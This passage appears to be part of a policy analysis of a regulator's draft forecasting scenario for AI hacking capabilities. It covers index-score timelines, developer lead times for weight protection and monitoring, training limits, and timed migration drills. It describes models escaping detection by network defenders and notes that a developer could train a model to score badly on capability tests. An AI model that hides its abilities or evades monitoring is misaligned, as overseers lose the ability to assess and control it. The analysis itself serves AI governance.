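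However, nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test could not show whether a model would escape notice. The draft uses "the dangerous level" to mean the ability to escape notice, and 190 is a guess at when models will have it.

A wrong guess could make the draft's timeline too long. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, scores about 161 on the index in the data that Epoch AI publishes with its trend estimate. GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, scores 169. If models learn to avoid detection eight points earlier than the draft assumes, at 182 instead of 190, the severe path reaches that score in three and a half months, half the time the draft allows.

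The regulator should therefore also build a simulated network with defenders, and treat the dangerous level as reached once a model beats it, whatever the model's index score. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The severe path leaves only seven months, so the regulator would need to start building at once.

Another possible variable is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. But loss is a poor choice for a scenario about hacking. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not reflect the second stage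 of training, which teaches models to write code and solve problems.

The index is an imperfect measure too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest index scores, one of which had broken into Zero Energy in all twelve attempts.

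### A developer with a nine-month lead time

Suppose a developer needs two months for identity checks, five for monitoring and nine for weight protection. It can work on all three at once, so its lead time is nine months. The time until the dangerous level is

(190 − 174) ÷ yearly gain × 12,

or about 14 months at 14 points a year and 7 months at 28.

| | Dangerous level reached | Safeguards ready | Result |
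|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline path | Month 14 | Month 9 | 5 months to spare |
| Severe path | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months late |

The draft's standard for developers is the severe path, so this developer falls short, entirely because of its weight protection. It has to start work immediately and save two months. For example, it could secure its newest model before older ones, or pay more for faster delivery of equipment.

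It may not train a model past 185 until it finishes. It would have to test unfinished versions during training and stop when one reaches the limit. The limit is five points below 190 because scores can jump by that much in one release, as they did with Claude Fable 5.2.

This limit does not delay the developer on the baseline path, because models reach 185 after about nine and a half months, when the safeguards are ready. On the severe path, models reach 185 in late April 2027, and the developer has to wait a little over four months. A limit that takes effect only if progress is fast is much easier to justify than an immediate pause.

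Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers can game limits on perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. In their example, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would get an infinitely bad perplexity score. In this scenario, a developer could similarly train a model to do badly on the index's tests, so auditors would have to try to draw out hidden abilities.

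The other weakness is that a developer under a limit will keep inventing better training methods. Someone might steal them during the limit, and the developer can use them all at once when it ends. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit because it gives more time. The sudden catch-up is less worrying in this scenario, since the limit ends only when the safeguards are ready, but the developer should protect its training methods as carefully as its model weights.

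A two-month delay matters because the safeguards are most useful for only a short time. KBY Technologies reports that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to match today's best hacking abilities during 2027. If that gap holds on the severe path, anyone could download a model at the dangerous level starting sometime between months 11 and 13. The developer's safeguards would give hospitals and power companies four to six months to prepare, and a two-month delay would use up at least a third of that.

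### A higher starting score

The draft starts from the best public score, although its capability variable includes unreleased models. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points out that *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* refers to an internal Anthropic model that scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Those scores are not comparable with Epoch's, but a similar gap above 174 would put the internal model near 181.

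From 181, the best models would reach 190 in about eight months on the baseline path and four on the severe one. The developer with a nine-month lead time would be one month late even if progress did not speed up, and five months late if its pace doubled. A regulator should therefore collect internal scores before it sets the starting point. Doing so could matter more than the choice between the two paths.

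### Timing a claim of six months

Suppose the developer says that weight protection will take six months instead of nine. The developer would then finish a month before the severe path reaches 190, and would pass instead of failing. The regulator can't accept the shorter estimate without evidence, because the developer gains so much from it.

The developer's plan allows one month for installing equipment and five for moving 500 employees onto a secure system, in ten groups of 50. Each group has 15 days. The regulator picks two groups at random and times their moves, one after the other.

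| Average time per group | Ten groups | Total lead time | Result on the severe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as planned | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month to spare |
| 18 days | 6 months | 7 months | Just in time |
| 24 days | 8 months | 9 months | 2 months late |

A three-day delay per group uses up the whole margin. The regulator times two groups because the first may be slowed by problems that the staff then learn to avoid. Choosing them at random prevents the developer from volunteering its most organized team. The developer could also assign 40 technicians to the drill when it has only ten for the rest of the work, so observers should record who helps and for how long.

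The drill should test security as well as speed. After each move, hired intruders should try to steal the group's files. Otherwise, the developer could pass by quickly moving everyone to a system that doesn't protect them. The drill can't show how long equipment will take to arrive, so the regulator would also need to see signed orders with delivery dates.

The drill takes one to two months, but the developer loses little, because it has to move both groups to the new system anyway and they stay there afterward. Outside evaluators already working at the company could do the timing. Anthropic plans to host such evaluators, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and have them verify safety practices, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

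### Three possible readings in May 2027

The regulator reviews the scenario after six months.

| Best score | Yearly pace since November | Time until 190 at that pace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 14 points | 8 months | Let the scenario stand |
| 188 | 28 points | Less than 1 month | Tighten it |
| 195 | 42 points | Passed in mid-April | Rewrite it |

A score of 181 means progress has followed the baseline path. The developer that began nine months of work in November has three months left. Even if the rate of progress doubles from here, models will take about four months to reach 190, so the developer now has a month to spare. But scores for the best recent models have a margin of error of about three points either way. If the true score is 184, the developer could still finish slightly late, so the regulator should keep the 185 limit until the work is done. A developer that has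 done nothing since November can no longer finish in time even on the baseline path, because it needs nine months and has only eight.

A reading of 188 means progress has followed the severe path exactly. The regulator can keep the narrative and the safeguards, but it needs a faster severe path, because the old one is now a reasonable forecast. It should also check scores monthly instead of every six months. With a three-point margin of error, the best model might already be at 191, so the regulator should act as if it had reached the dangerous level and refuse any request for more time.

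At 195, the severe path was not severe enough. As a result, a developer that truthfully claimed a six-month lead time, and proved it in a drill, would have passed the test in November even though its safeguards would not be ready until the end of May. If it trained the record-setting models, it had a model above 190 with poorly protected weights for about six weeks from mid-April. The developer with the nine-month lead time failed the test, so the 185 limit stopped it from training such a model. The new draft should apply the limit to every developer until its safeguards are ready, even if it passes the test.

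The regulator should also ask why it chose 28 points. Epoch's data put the best score at about 162 in June 2026 and at 174 five months later, which is already a pace of about 28 points a year. Five months is a short period, and Bogaart and colleagues warned that Fable 5.2's score was "just one data point". Still, a severe path at that pace did not allow for further acceleration. Replacing 28 with 42 would repeat the mistake, because 42 is only the latest pace. The regulator first needs to find out what caused the acceleration and whether it could continue.

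The regulator should also check the 190 level, which it can do directly for the first time. It can take the model that scored 195 and run it against a simulated network with defenders. If the defenders catch it every time, the level was too low and the scenario has exaggerated the danger. If it gets through, the regulator should test older models to find out when the danger began, which may have been well before April.
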